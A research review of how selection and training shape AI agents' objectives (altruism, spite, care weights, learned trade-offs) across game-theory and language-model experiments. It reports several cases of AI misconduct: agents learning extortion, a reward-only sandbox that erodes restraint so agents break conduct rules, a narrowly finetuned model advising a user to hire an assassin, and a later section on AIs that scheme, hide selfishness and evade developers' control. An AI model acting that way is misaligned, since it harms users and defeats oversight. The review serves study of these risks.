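Wolfe and Plotkin didn't let selection act on the agents or their learning rates. Selection during the collapse would probably have removed the slow learners, which received lower rewards than the fast ones because they were still cooperating with defectors. Population-based training often tunes learning rates by this kind of selection, so it could destroy the variety that makes later cooperation possible.

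Adding a little random noise to the updates can also preserve that variety. It led a population with equal learning rates to cooperate, although it didn't help an isolated pair. The simulations are also limited because they gave each agent exact information about how its payoff against the entire population would change. In addition, an agent's strategy could respond only to its partner's last move, which mostly excluded extortionate strategies because they also depend on the agent's own last move.

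### Adapting within an episode

Modern AI systems can change their behaviour without changing their weights. A *sequence model*, such as a language model, bases its next action on everything that has happened so far, so it can adapt to a new partner during one episode. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Training changes the same model's weights much more slowly, across episodes.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such agents train together. The agents were small recurrent neural networks that played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1, −1, 2 and 0. Each agent trained only to raise its own payoff. It played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a randomly generated fixed strategy. The agent was not told who its partner was, so it had to work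 out how to respond from the partner's moves.

The researchers trained agents with two methods, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called advantage actor-critic (A2C) and predictive policy improvement (PPI). With PPI, an agent learned to predict how games would continue, simulated 15 rounds ahead and favoured actions with better predicted results. Under both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

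Two further experiments removed the need to infer the partner's strategy. In one, agents trained only with another learning agent. In the other, they still met varied partners, but the researchers told them at the start of each episode whether the partner was a learner or which fixed strategy it used. Both changes led to mutual defection. Varied partners were therefore not enough to produce cooperation when agents didn't need to infer which kind they faced. The first experiment is harder to interpret for PPI because removing the fixed strategies also changed the agents' pretraining data.

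Weis and colleagues then examined the process in stages:

1. They trained a PPI agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy during an episode and respond well to it.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion. It made the frozen agent adapt by cooperating, then took more than an equal share of the gains.
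3. They paired two agents that had both learned extortion and continued training. Each agent's pressure made the other cooperate more within the episode, and changes to the weights reinforced this until both cooperated.

The frozen agent in the second stage is a follower because it adapts within the episode, while the new agent's weights stay fixed until the episode ends. The new agent also meets the condition for leadership, because it is trained on rewards that include the effect of its partner's response. In the third stage both agents try to lead, as in the market where two leading firms earn nothing. The agents do better than those firms because each can lead its partner only by rewarding cooperation, and both respond to those rewards.

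Earlier methods for influencing how a partner learns usually required developers to build in a difference in learning speed. Some calculated how the partner's next weight update would respond to the agent's behaviour. Others divided the population into naive agents that updated their weights quickly and slower agents that learned to influence them. Weis and colleagues got a similar effect from ordinary training, because adaptation within each episode replaced the naive agents' weight updates.

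The outcome was less reliable with A2C. In the second stage, the new A2C agent averaged about 1.25 per round against its frozen partner, compared with about 0.9 for PPI. A payoff of 1.25 leaves the partner at most 0.5. In the third stage, pairs of A2C agents first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random starting point. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. These results all come from small networks playing one game, so larger models may behave differently.

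The earlier argument about hidden objectives assumed that an agent's objective can't influence a new, anonymous partner. Weis and colleagues did not select among objectives, but their experiment matters for that argument. If the partner adapts during the episode, the agent's objective can influence it through the agent's early moves, even if the two never meet again. Selection under random matching could then favour objectives for the responses they produce in partners, provided that episodes are long enough for partners to respond and scores include the later rounds.

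## Whether selection favours objectives, fixed actions or learned trade-offs

Nearly all the results so far assume that an agent inherits an objective and learns to pursue it. An agent could instead inherit an action and repeat it whatever its partner does. A spiteful firm gains because its selfish rival responds by cutting output, so it gains nothing from spite if the rival's output is fixed.

DiGiovanni and colleagues examined whether altruism and spite survive when selection can also produce *fixed-action agents*, which take the same action against everyone. The other agents in their model are *optimisers*. Each optimiser has a care weight and takes the action that best serves its objective against the partner it faces. Before two agents play, each knows the other's care weight or fixed action.

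### Agents that ignore their partners

Suppose every firm in the two-firm market with k = −1 is a fixed-action agent that sells the selfish output. A spiteful mutant then earns less than the other firms, as it did when rivals couldn't see its spite, so it can't invade.

However, fixed-action firms can enter a population of spiteful firms with the stable care weight of −1/3. The residents each sell 0.375 and earn 0.094. If a mutant always sells 0.375, the residents still sell 0.375 in response, and the mutant earns the same as they do. No other fixed output would earn it more, because an optimiser with some care weight would choose almost any output the mutant could commit to, and the residents already resist mutants with any other care weight.

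DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that two kinds of population are *neutrally stable*, meaning that no rare mutant earns more than the residents but some earn exactly as much. In one, everyone always plays the Nash equilibrium of the base game (the game in material payoffs). In the other, everyone has a care weight that was already stable among optimisers. No population in the enlarged model is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense. These results hold for symmetric two-player games in which each pair of care weights has a single equilibrium and two technical conditions are met.

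Neutral stability protects a population only weakly, because selection doesn't remove mutants that earn as much as the residents. Suppose that, by chance, firms that always sell 0.375 come to make up more than about 11 percent of the spiteful population. A mutant with a milder care weight of −1/4 then earns more than everyone else, because it sells less than the residents do and the fixed-action firms don't respond by selling more. Spite can therefore start to decline once enough agents have stopped responding to it.

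### When optimising lowers the payoff

An optimiser has to work out a reply to each partner, and a fixed-action agent does not. Suppose this extra work lowers an optimiser's material payoff by some small amount. If agents play only one game, no objective survives, including the selfish one. The proof is short:

1. Take any population of optimisers with the same care weight. They settle on some action.
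2. A mutant that always takes that action gets the same replies and the same payoff from the game, but it avoids the cost of optimising. It earns more, so it can invade.
3. A population of fixed-action agents can resist other fixed actions only if its action is a best reply to itself in material payoff. That action is the base game's Nash equilibrium.
4. An optimiser that enters such a population can't move its partners, so it earns at most what they earn from the game, minus its cost.

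The only stable strategy is therefore to play the base game's equilibrium without any reasoning. Firms and teammates earn the same as they did when objectives were hidden, even though everything is now visible.

The result holds for any positive cost, but a tiny cost gives the fixed-action agents only a tiny advantage. With a cost of 0.00001, the ratio of fixed-action agents to optimisers would grow by only 0.001 percent per unit of time under the replicator dynamic, so most training runs would end long before the advantage mattered.

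The optimiser and its fixed-action copy otherwise tie, so a tiny penalty can decide which one selection favours. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) describes a different case, in which agents that follow conditional rules coexist with defectors. A small penalty for complexity lowers the conditional agents' stable share of the population but doesn't eliminate them, because over a range of shares they outperform defectors by more than the penalty.

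### One care weight for many games

Objectives have a different advantage when agents face several games. An action that suits a team may suit a market badly, so a fixed-action agent needs a separate action for each game, while an optimiser can apply one care weight in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore lower an agent's payoff by a *per-parameter penalty* for every distinct number in its strategy. A fixed-action agent with two actions incurs the penalty twice, while an optimiser incurs it once, plus 0.00001 for the work of optimising.

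The simulation had ten agents that divided their time between two versions of the externality game, both with m = 1. Each agent began as an optimiser or a fixed-action agent with equal probability, and its care weight or actions came from a normal distribution centred on zero. In each of the 30 rounds, nearly every agent switched to the best reply to a randomly chosen member of the population, with penalties included. The rest, at most 1 percent on average and none in the last rounds, switched to a random strategy.

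For most runs, the researchers set the penalty near the smallest value at which optimisers almost always took over. The runs therefore show which care weights emerge once the penalty is large enough, but not whether real penalties are that large.

| The two games | Penalty | Care weight that emerged |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.001 in half of play, k between −0.9 and 0.9 in the other half | 0.001 | Same sign as the second k and larger when it is stronger; about zero when it is between −0.1 and 0.1 |
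| k = −0.5 and k = 0.5 | 0.002 | Falls as the negative game becomes more common; positive when the two are equally common |
| k = −0.75 and k = 0.05 | 0.002 | Negative even when the negative game is fairly rare; roughly constant once it exceeds a tenth of play |
| k = −0.05 and k = 0.75 | 0.002 | The reverse pattern, with altruism |

Selection only weakly favours one care weight over another in a game with weak externalities, so the game with stronger externalities mostly determines the care weight. When k is 0.001 in one game, the care weight should be close to the single-game value for the other, k/(2 − k). That value is 0.82 at k = 0.9 and −0.31 at k = −0.9.

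An equal mix of the −0.5 and 0.5 games favours altruism for a similar reason. Selfish agents choose an action of 0.667 in the positive game and 0.4 in the negative one. Because a partner's response matters more when actions are larger, selection on the care weight is about 2.8 times as strong in the positive game. The two pressures balance at a care weight of about 0.15. When 70 percent of play was in the negative game, the simulated agents were practically selfish, with a care weight of 0.0004.

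Optimisers lost when a single fixed action was good enough. This happened when the two games were nearly identical (k = −0.01 and k = 0.001), and when one game made up only 0.005 percent of play.

### How large the penalty must be

The researchers also varied the penalty for the mix of k = −0.5 and k = 0.5. Without any penalty, most populations ended up playing the base game's equilibrium. At intermediate penalties, they cycled between selfish optimisers and fixed-action agents that exploited them. A penalty of 0.0015 was enough for optimisers with a care weight to take over in every mix tested.

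A direct calculation gives nearly the same threshold. In an equal mix of the two games, where residents have a care weight of 0.15, a mutant could use the best fixed action for each game. It would act as the leader in both and earn about 0.0014 more per game than the residents, before penalties. A penalty just above that removes the gain from using a second action. If nine tenths of play is in one game, tailoring an action to the other gains much less, so a smaller penalty is enough.

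A penalty of 0.0015 is about half a percent of what these agents earn, but it is 150 times the penalty for optimising. DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that this ratio might look unrealistically large, but argue that an agent develops a general way of optimising once, whereas it has to learn a rule for every new context and recognise when each rule applies. This makes a high ratio plausible for agents with very varied tasks, but nobody has measured it.

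The return of other-regarding objectives doesn't always help the population. Average payoffs were highest under large penalties when the negative game made up at most 70 percent of play. At 90 percent, the objective that returned was spite, so average payoffs under large penalties were close to the lowest for any penalty size.

Several features of the simulations limit what they show about selection. Agents switched directly to best replies instead of reproducing in proportion to their payoffs, and the researchers say this procedure fits learning within a lifetime better than genetic inheritance. An optimiser could have only one care weight for both games. The model also left out other simple objectives, such as a dislike of inequality, which might carry over between games better than a care weight.

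The assumption that agents can see each other's strategies matters as much for fixed actions as for objectives, because a fixed-action agent can exploit selfish optimisers only if they know its action and adapt to it.

An objective may have another advantage that this model omits. As DiGiovanni and colleagues note, Nikolaus Robalino and Arthur Robson studied agents that meet entirely new games. An agent that knows its own preferences and can learn those of others can work out how to respond to a new game, which a list of fixed actions wouldn't cover.

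### The cost of a secret handshake

Penalties for complexity also weaken the secret-handshake argument that only efficient populations can last. A handshake mutant has to treat residents and its own kind differently. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this is more complex than either optimising or repeating one action, and they give it a larger penalty. In a single game, the fixed base-game action then remains evolutionarily stable, because a rare handshake mutant earns no more than the residents do when it meets them and also bears the extra penalty.

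If the handshake slightly lowers a firm's payoff, the mutants can still invade, but with more difficulty. Two handshake firms earn 0.125 each, compared with 0.111 for the residents. If the handshake lowers a firm's payoff by 0.0001, the mutants do better than the residents only once they exceed about 0.7 percent of the population. They could pass that threshold by chance in a small population, or through a matching rule that often pairs an agent with its own copies. For agents that play several games, the researchers only conjecture that a large enough reduction in payoff keeps the handshake out.

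They suggest that their results might extend to reinforcement learning, where developers often penalise complex policies and neural networks seem to have a built-in bias towards simple functions. The analogy is incomplete because complexity in the model reduces the number of copies an agent leaves, whereas a bias in training affects which policy a learner finds and need not change the score used for selection.

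### Shocks that hit every copy at once

Fixed actions and care weights are both set in advance, but an agent could also learn from experience how to weigh one goal against another. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection favours this kind of learning in *Alignment by Socialization*. In their model, no agent's payoff depends on what another agent does, so commitment, recognition and partners' responses play no part, and the model can't predict altruism or spite.

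Each agent chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. In every generation, the environment rewards one of the two actions, and only copies that took that action reproduce. All copies of an agent, together called its *lineage*, face the same situation and are rewarded for the same action.

Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and conduct in the other 20 percent. A copy that always does the task succeeds 80 percent of the time, the best any single copy can do. But if all copies do this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, which takes five generations on average.

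A lineage can instead send 80 percent of its copies to the task and 20 percent to conduct. A copy then succeeds only 68 percent of the time on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but some copies always survive. If every successful copy produces two new ones, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.6 when the environment rewards the task and shrinks to 0.4 of its size when it rewards conduct. Over ten generations, eight rewarding the task and two rewarding conduct, the lineage grows by a factor of about 6.9. A lineage that split its copies 90 to 10 would grow by a factor of only 4.4.

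The ranking reverses if lineages are compared by *average* size. After ten generations, a lineage that always does the task has an 11 percent chance of being 1,024 times its original size, and is otherwise extinct. Its average size is about 110 times the original, compared with about 22 times for the lineage that splits 80 to 20. But long-run growth depends on the typical sequence of generations, in which the lineage that always does the task goes extinct.

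Let q be the share of generations in which the environment rewards the task, and f the share of copies that do the task. Compared with the best possible lineage, the growth rate is lower by

q ln(q/f) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − f)]

per generation. With several kinds of situation, the loss is the average of this quantity, weighted by how often each situation occurs. It is zero only when f = q in every situation, which is known as *probability matching*. The 90 to 10 split has a loss of 0.044, so after ten generations that lineage is about 64 percent as large as the matching one. If f is 1 while q is below 1, the loss is infinite.

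This is another reason for selection to favour something other than maximising one's own expected material payoff. It doesn't depend on the learner's limits, as the thirst penalty in Singh's experiments does, or on influencing a partner, as spite in a market does. It requires several strict assumptions, and Brennan and colleagues work out what happens when two of them fail.

One condition is that all copies face the same shock. If each copy's shock were drawn independently, always doing the task would be best. The best proportion of copies doing the task is about 88 percent when the shock is shared in half of all generations, and 97 percent when it is shared in a tenth of them.

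Exact matching also requires that unsuccessful copies produce no new copies. If copies that wrongly do the task still produce a tenth as many new copies as successful ones, the best share of copies doing the task rises from 80 to 89 percent. Once they produce a fifth as many, the lineage does best if every copy always does the task. Many selection schemes let unsuccessful copies reproduce at least this much, so exact matching is probably rare in practice.

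The mathematics also treats a lineage as infinitely large. If a lineage has ten copies that each do the task with probability 0.8, there is an 11 percent chance that all ten do it, and a conduct reward in that generation would then wipe out the lineage.

### Fixed weights and learned trade-offs

Brennan and colleagues compare three ways of settling the conflict. A *task-only* policy always does the task. A *fixed linear* policy gives the two goals constant weights. If u_T measures how much is at stake in the task and u_C how much is at stake in the rule of conduct, it does the task with probability

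1 / (1 + exp[−(w_T·u_T − w_C·u_C)])

where w_T and w_C are the weights. A *learned* policy counts what the environment has rewarded. With no prior leaning either way, after n encounters with a situation in which the environment rewarded the task r times, it does the task with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2).

Under the fixed linear policy, if w_T is positive, the probability of doing the task approaches one as the task's stakes rise, even in situations where people never reward it. An assistant with such weights would almost certainly send a document it should never share if the request were urgent enough. Setting w_T to zero prevents this, but the agent then does the task at most half the time in any situation, including those where people nearly always want it done.

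The researchers compared the policies in an environment with 144 equally likely situations, in which each kind of stakes ranged from 0.25 to 3. People sometimes rewarded each action when the conduct stakes were below 2. In the 60 situations where the conduct stakes were 2 or more, they never rewarded the task.

- Task-only lineages lasted 1.6 generations on average.
- The best fixed weights were 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct, with a growth loss of 0.074 per generation. At conduct stakes of 2.5, where people never reward the task, this policy does it more often than not once the task stakes exceed 3.4.
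- The learned policy's loss fell below that of the best fixed weights after about 1,260 generations, or nine encounters with each situation. After 20,000 generations it was 0.005.

Even then, the learned policy broke the rule more often than the fixed linear one in 20 of the 60 situations where people never rewarded the task. But it never responds to the stakes, so raising them can't push it towards a violation.

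The fixed policy fails in this comparison because it applies the same two weights in every situation. Brennan and colleagues point out that a single score for each action could reproduce the learned policy exactly if the scores depended on the situation in the right way. The comparison therefore doesn't show that objectives in general are inferior to learned trade-offs.

The learned policy also stores a separate estimate for each of the 144 situations without any penalty. It uses 142 more numbers than the fixed policy and gains about 0.069 in growth, so if DiGiovanni's per-parameter penalty were applied, a penalty above roughly 0.0005 per number per generation would favour the two fixed weights, despite their violations.

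Selection can produce the learned trade-off even if no agent learns. Suppose a population contains many lineages, each with its own inherited probability of doing the task, spread evenly between zero and one. Lineages with high probabilities grow more when the environment rewards the task, and those with low probabilities grow more when it rewards conduct. The population's average probability then follows the same formula, (r + 1)/(n + 2). An observer couldn't tell from this average alone whether the agents had learned a trade-off or selection had changed the mix of lineages with fixed probabilities.

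### Later training that rewards only the task

What an agent has learned in one environment can change in the next. Brennan and colleagues consider an agent that has faced a situation many times among people who never rewarded it for doing the task there. It then enters a *sandbox*, a training environment where an automated scorer rewards only task completion. The table gives the number of sandbox encounters before at least half the copies of the agent break the rule, and the number before an evaluator who checks one decision per encounter is more likely than not to have seen a violation.

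| Memory | Earlier encounters with people | Half the copies violate after | First violation likely after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Moves a tenth of the way towards each new result | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Moves a tenth of the way towards each new result | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

If an agent weights all its experience equally, a hundred times as much experience with people delays the reversal a hundredfold, but the first violation only about ninefold. The time to a first violation grows with the square root of earlier experience and shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, because any copy can be the first to break the rule. An agent that gives more weight to recent results loses its restraint within a few encounters, however long it spent among people.

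A built-in prohibition avoids this problem because later rewards cannot change it. But it may forbid an action that people sometimes reward. If they reward that action in 5 percent of encounters, and unrewarded copies leave no descendants, a lineage that never takes it dies out after 20 encounters on average.

### What small neural networks learned

The counting rule is an idealisation, so Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks in the same environment. Each had two hidden layers of 32 units and took the two stakes as input. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward. Others used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that were rewarded. Networks of each kind trained either on the newest observation alone or, using a technique called *replay*, on samples from their whole history.

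All networks spent 20,000 generations in the human environment and then 3,000 in the sandbox, where they met each situation about 21 times. The table shows averages over five runs. A violation means doing the task where people never rewarded it.

| Learner | Growth loss after human training | Violation probability in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | 0.005 | 0.13 at the end |
| Prediction with replay | 0.001 | 0.12 at the end |
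| Prediction without replay | 0.13 | Above 0.97 after 3.5 encounters |
| REINFORCE with replay | 1.1 and rising | At most 0.0001 at the end |
| REINFORCE without replay | 1.3 | 1.0 after 10 encounters |

Only the prediction network with replay came close to matching the reward frequencies. The REINFORCE networks moved towards always taking the action that was rewarded more often, which is best for a single copy but eventually wipes out a lineage whose members all face the same shocks. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore didn't produce the behaviour that selection favours in this model. The researchers trained every network by gradient descent and never copied or discarded networks according to their success, so there was no slower process of selection that could have corrected this.

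Replay preserved whatever a network had learned, good or bad. When the prediction network with replay started with 2,000 generations in the sandbox, it still broke the rule about 10 percent of the time after 20,000 generations among people. Without replay, the violation rate fell below 10 percent within about 30 generations.

The networks also differed in situations beyond their training. With the conduct stakes kept at 2.5 and the task stakes raised to 6, twice the highest value in training, the prediction networks did the forbidden task 8 or 9 percent of the time. The REINFORCE networks did it 69 percent of the time with replay and 83 percent without. To test whether a clear label would help, the researchers gave another prediction network an extra input that marked the situations where people never reward the task. This network did the forbidden task 43 percent of the time.

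## What the theory implies for AI training and deployment

The results so far depend on four premises. Agents' objectives have to differ, copies have to inherit them, an agent's success has to depend on what other agents do, and those agents have to respond to its objective. If either of the first two fails, selection can't change objectives. If the third fails, each agent faces a single-agent problem, and selection favours an objective other than the material payoff mainly when it helps a limited learner. If only the fourth fails, matching and ranking can still favour morality or spite, but an objective has no value as a commitment.

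*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes a checklist for regulators that covers the first two premises. Regulators would ask whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether prompts, memories or code persist in the copies, whether anything changes them, whether rewards or market performance select among the copies, and whether the system can act through tools such as browsers and cloud accounts. A system with all five properties can evolve. To predict which objectives would spread, regulators would also need to know how the agents affect and respond to each other.

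| Setting | Do objectives vary? | Do copies inherit them? | Does success depend on other agents? | Do partners respond to the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved reward weights | Yes, by mutation | Yes | Yes, in a shared environment | Only if they have time to adapt |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning of language models | Usually not, since one reward function serves all copies | Model weights carry over | Yes | If they adapt during an episode |
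| Developers choosing which model to release | Possibly | Partly, through shared data, code and weights | Rarely in tests, more in the market | Weakly |
| Customers choosing agents | Yes, through prompts and fine-tuning | Yes, when firms copy what works | Yes, in markets and negotiations | If they can recognise the agent |

Evolved reward weights fit the theory best because researchers build its first two premises into the program. But commitment could give DeepMind's reward networks little advantage under random matching, because partners changed every episode.

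In ordinary multi-agent training of language models, the developer writes one reward function and keeps it fixed. The copies of the model learn new behaviour, but there is no selection among reward functions. The theory applies directly only if the developer also runs a slower search over reward functions.

Inheritance is looser when a developer chooses which model to release. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI innovations spread across lineages and that designs often change in large leaps, both of which weaken the analogy with natural selection. Developers also tend to test each candidate alone. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, coding agents rewrite their own code, and Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that scores on two sets of coding problems largely determine which agents produce offspring. One agent's score doesn't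 depend on another's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect this selection to favour altruism or spite.

Selection by customers is closer to what the theory describes. Hadfield and Koh observe that an agent's value to one buyer depends on which agents other buyers have. One type may work well with its own kind, while another does well against a rival type. They also raise the possibility that a seller could supply competing firms with agents that keep prices high.

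### Whether training leaves an objective to select

In DeepMind's experiment, the reward network and the policy network were separate. When a developer trains a language model by reinforcement learning, the reward function stays in the training program, and the released model consists only of the resulting weights. Choosing among models can favour one objective over another only if those weights contain something that works as an objective. It would have to rank outcomes and guide behaviour in new situations.

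A single training run doesn't choose among whole agents either. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler's remark that in machine learning "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures". But gradient training could have a similar effect to selection. Suppose a network contains a number that works like a care weight, and training rewards only the network's own score. If partners respond during the scored episode, the gradient includes the effect of their response. In the externality game, training would then push that number towards the reaction slope R′, which is also where selection stops. However, the network could get the same score without a care weight by learning what to do against each kind of partner.

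In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, consider two ways training might give a model a goal. In the first, the model picks up rough motivations that happen to earn reward, and some of these later develop into a stable goal. The model may then go on scoring well only because doing so serves that goal. Early training would therefore matter a great deal, and developers would have to predict both the early motivations and the goal that develops from them. In the second, the order of training makes little difference, and the result depends on which solutions score best and which of them neural networks tend to find. Developers could then influence the goal only by changing what training rewards. The researchers don't know which account is right.

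The evidence on current models is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models chose as if maximising a consistent utility function, and one that challenges the idea that their preferences are stable. They also mention a model that advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin after researchers had trained it to write insecure code. The narrow training evidently affected more than the model's coding, though what changed may not have been an objective.

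Boudry doubts that language models have goals like the persistent drives of evolved creatures. He describes software's targets as narrow and context-dependent, and notes that many AI products are loose collections of specialised models that run only when needed. These are good reasons not to expect a survival instinct, but they matter less for the theory of altruism and spite, which doesn't require drives or a sense of self. The spiteful fishing agent has only a reward function with a negative number in it, which is the kind of narrow target he means.

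### Training language models in mixed-motive games

Language models often start out cooperative. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) mentions an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 percent of prisoner's dilemmas, nearly double the human rate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such tendencies persist through reinforcement learning.

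They used three games for two players. The first was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the moves renamed A and B, so that models would be less likely to recognise it. In the second, agents repeatedly divided hats, books and balls, whose values to each agent changed between rounds. If there are q items of a kind and the agents ask for p_a and p_b of them, agent a receives

q·p_a / max(q, p_a + p_b)

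Suppose two agents are dividing ten hats and ten books. One values each hat at 10 and each book at 1, and the other has the opposite values. If each asks only for the items it values more, both earn 100. If both ask for everything, they split everything evenly and earn 55 each. If one asks for everything while the other asks only for the items it values more, the first earns 105 and the second earns 50, so the game is another prisoner's dilemma.

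The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each agent gets a private rock-paper-scissors hand that determines how much it values a pile of coins. Each agent sends one message and then proposes a division. Both see the hands and proposals before the next round.

Piche and colleagues trained several open models with a standard method in which each agent learned to raise its own reward. In all three games, average rewards fell to the level that greedy agents earn when they play each other. The greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that the researchers ran with little reasoning effort and found too cooperative.

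A different learning rule, Advantage Alignment, did better. An agent's *advantage* A is how much better an action turned out than the agent would normally expect. The standard method reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment instead uses

A₁(t) + βγ·A₂(t)·Σ γ^(t−k)·A₁(k), summed over earlier rounds k

where A₁ is the agent's own advantage, A₂ is its partner's, γ discounts distant rounds and β sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has recently done better than expected, the sum is positive, and training reinforces actions that help the partner. If it has done worse, training reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The factor multiplying A₂ therefore works like a care weight that changes sign with the agent's recent fortunes. Duque and colleagues derived the rule in 2025 for small neural networks, on the assumption that a partner is likelier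 to choose actions it values more, and Piche and colleagues adapted it to language models.

Agents trained this way earned more in total in all three games, and greedy learners couldn't exploit a fixed copy of one of these agents when they trained against it. The method requires the partner's advantages during training but not afterwards. A developer that trains both agents already has this information, but rival developers would have to share it.

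The experiment measured rewards and strategies but did not test whether the models' objectives changed. A model that always defects might care only about its own reward, or it might have come to prefer outcomes that are bad for its partner. To tell these apart, researchers could offer a trained model two outcomes that give it the same reward but give its partner different amounts. If it reliably chose the outcome that was worse for its partner, they could vary its own reward to measure how much it would give up to hurt its partner. An agent that gives up 1 unit of reward to make its partner lose 3 has a care weight of −1/3 or lower. The choice would have to come after the last round, because an agent that expects to meet its partner again may punish that partner for purely selfish reasons.

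### Selecting language-model agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) selected among agents instead of training them. Each population had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved the same arithmetic problem. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer. When one went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents didn't know the payment rules and got no feedback.

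One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. An agent needed to be right 80 percent of the time to break even, and the average agent at the start was right 37 percent of the time. The other market charged 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) that an agent produced, and ignored mistakes. In a control condition, the program removed two agents at random each round and chose parents at random. The researchers ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

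| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The token market never penalised accuracy, but accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. The correlation between the two traits was 0.82 across all agents. An objective could spread the same way, only because the prompt containing it also makes answers shorter. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, so anything else in that founder's prompt could have spread too.

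The experiment shows that prompts can satisfy the first two premises, variation and inheritance, at least for traits that affect behaviour. It doesn't test the other two, because no agent's answer affected another's income. Pilgrim and colleagues measured accuracy and length, not objectives.

Accuracy rose in the control condition, which had no selection. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but the model that rewrote the prompts may have tended to produce more careful ones. This kind of control also matters for experiments on cooperation. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language-model agents played a repeated donor game for ten generations. The top half survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, increased only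 unreliably with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o. Without a control for changes that arise in the rewriting itself, these results could come from the models' habits when they write strategies rather than from selection.

Other experiments select among strategies or whole models. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), language models wrote strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma under aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitudes, and the researchers converted the strategies to code before simulating selection. An attitude resembles an objective, but the coded strategy can't adapt to a new partner as a learner would. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes seven evolutionary tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic competed with classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. The researchers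 collected almost 32,000 decisions along with the models' stated reasons. These reasons are closer to evidence about objectives than the moves alone, but the reason a model gives for a move may not be what produced the move.

### Whether competition favours selfish AI

Much of the public argument about selection on AI concerns humans as well as other AI agents. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues from the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He imagines companies that give AI agents goals along with constraints. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better, and competitors will copy it. Hendrycks expects less altruistic AIs to outcompete any altruistic ones that developers build.

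"Selfish" means something different here than in economics. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. If customers copy the agents that serve them best, an agent that is selfish in the economists' sense will try to serve customers. The theorems about hidden objectives therefore don't establish Hendrycks's conclusion without a further argument that harming humans leads to more copies of an agent.

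His point about options is strongest when nobody reacts to the constraint, because a visible commitment can help if partners respond to it favourably.

Boudry and Friederich object more broadly that AI is *domesticated*, as dogs are, because humans decide which systems to develop and release and can discard those that seem deceptive or power-hungry. Hendrycks relies on three conditions for natural selection set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, some variants reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the difference. Dog breeding meets all three, yet breeders have often selected for meekness and obedience. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed it for lethality. They also agree that the danger Hendrycks describes would be real if AI systems went *feral*, copying themselves and competing without human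 supervision.

A scheming AI might hide its selfishness from its breeders. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to be the explanation, deception would have to build up over many generations without developers selecting effectively against it. Their reply answers the claim that selection creates selfish AIs, but they set aside the worry that training might produce a deceptive system in some other way.

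### The exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published an article on evolvable AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish a *breeder scenario*, in which humans control copying, from an *ecosystem scenario*, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they see two reasons why control may not last. Animal breeders selected traits that left their control intact, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive them. Any imperfect control also favours variants that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* summarises their proposals, which include restricting replication and changing selection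 pressures to put deception at a disadvantage.

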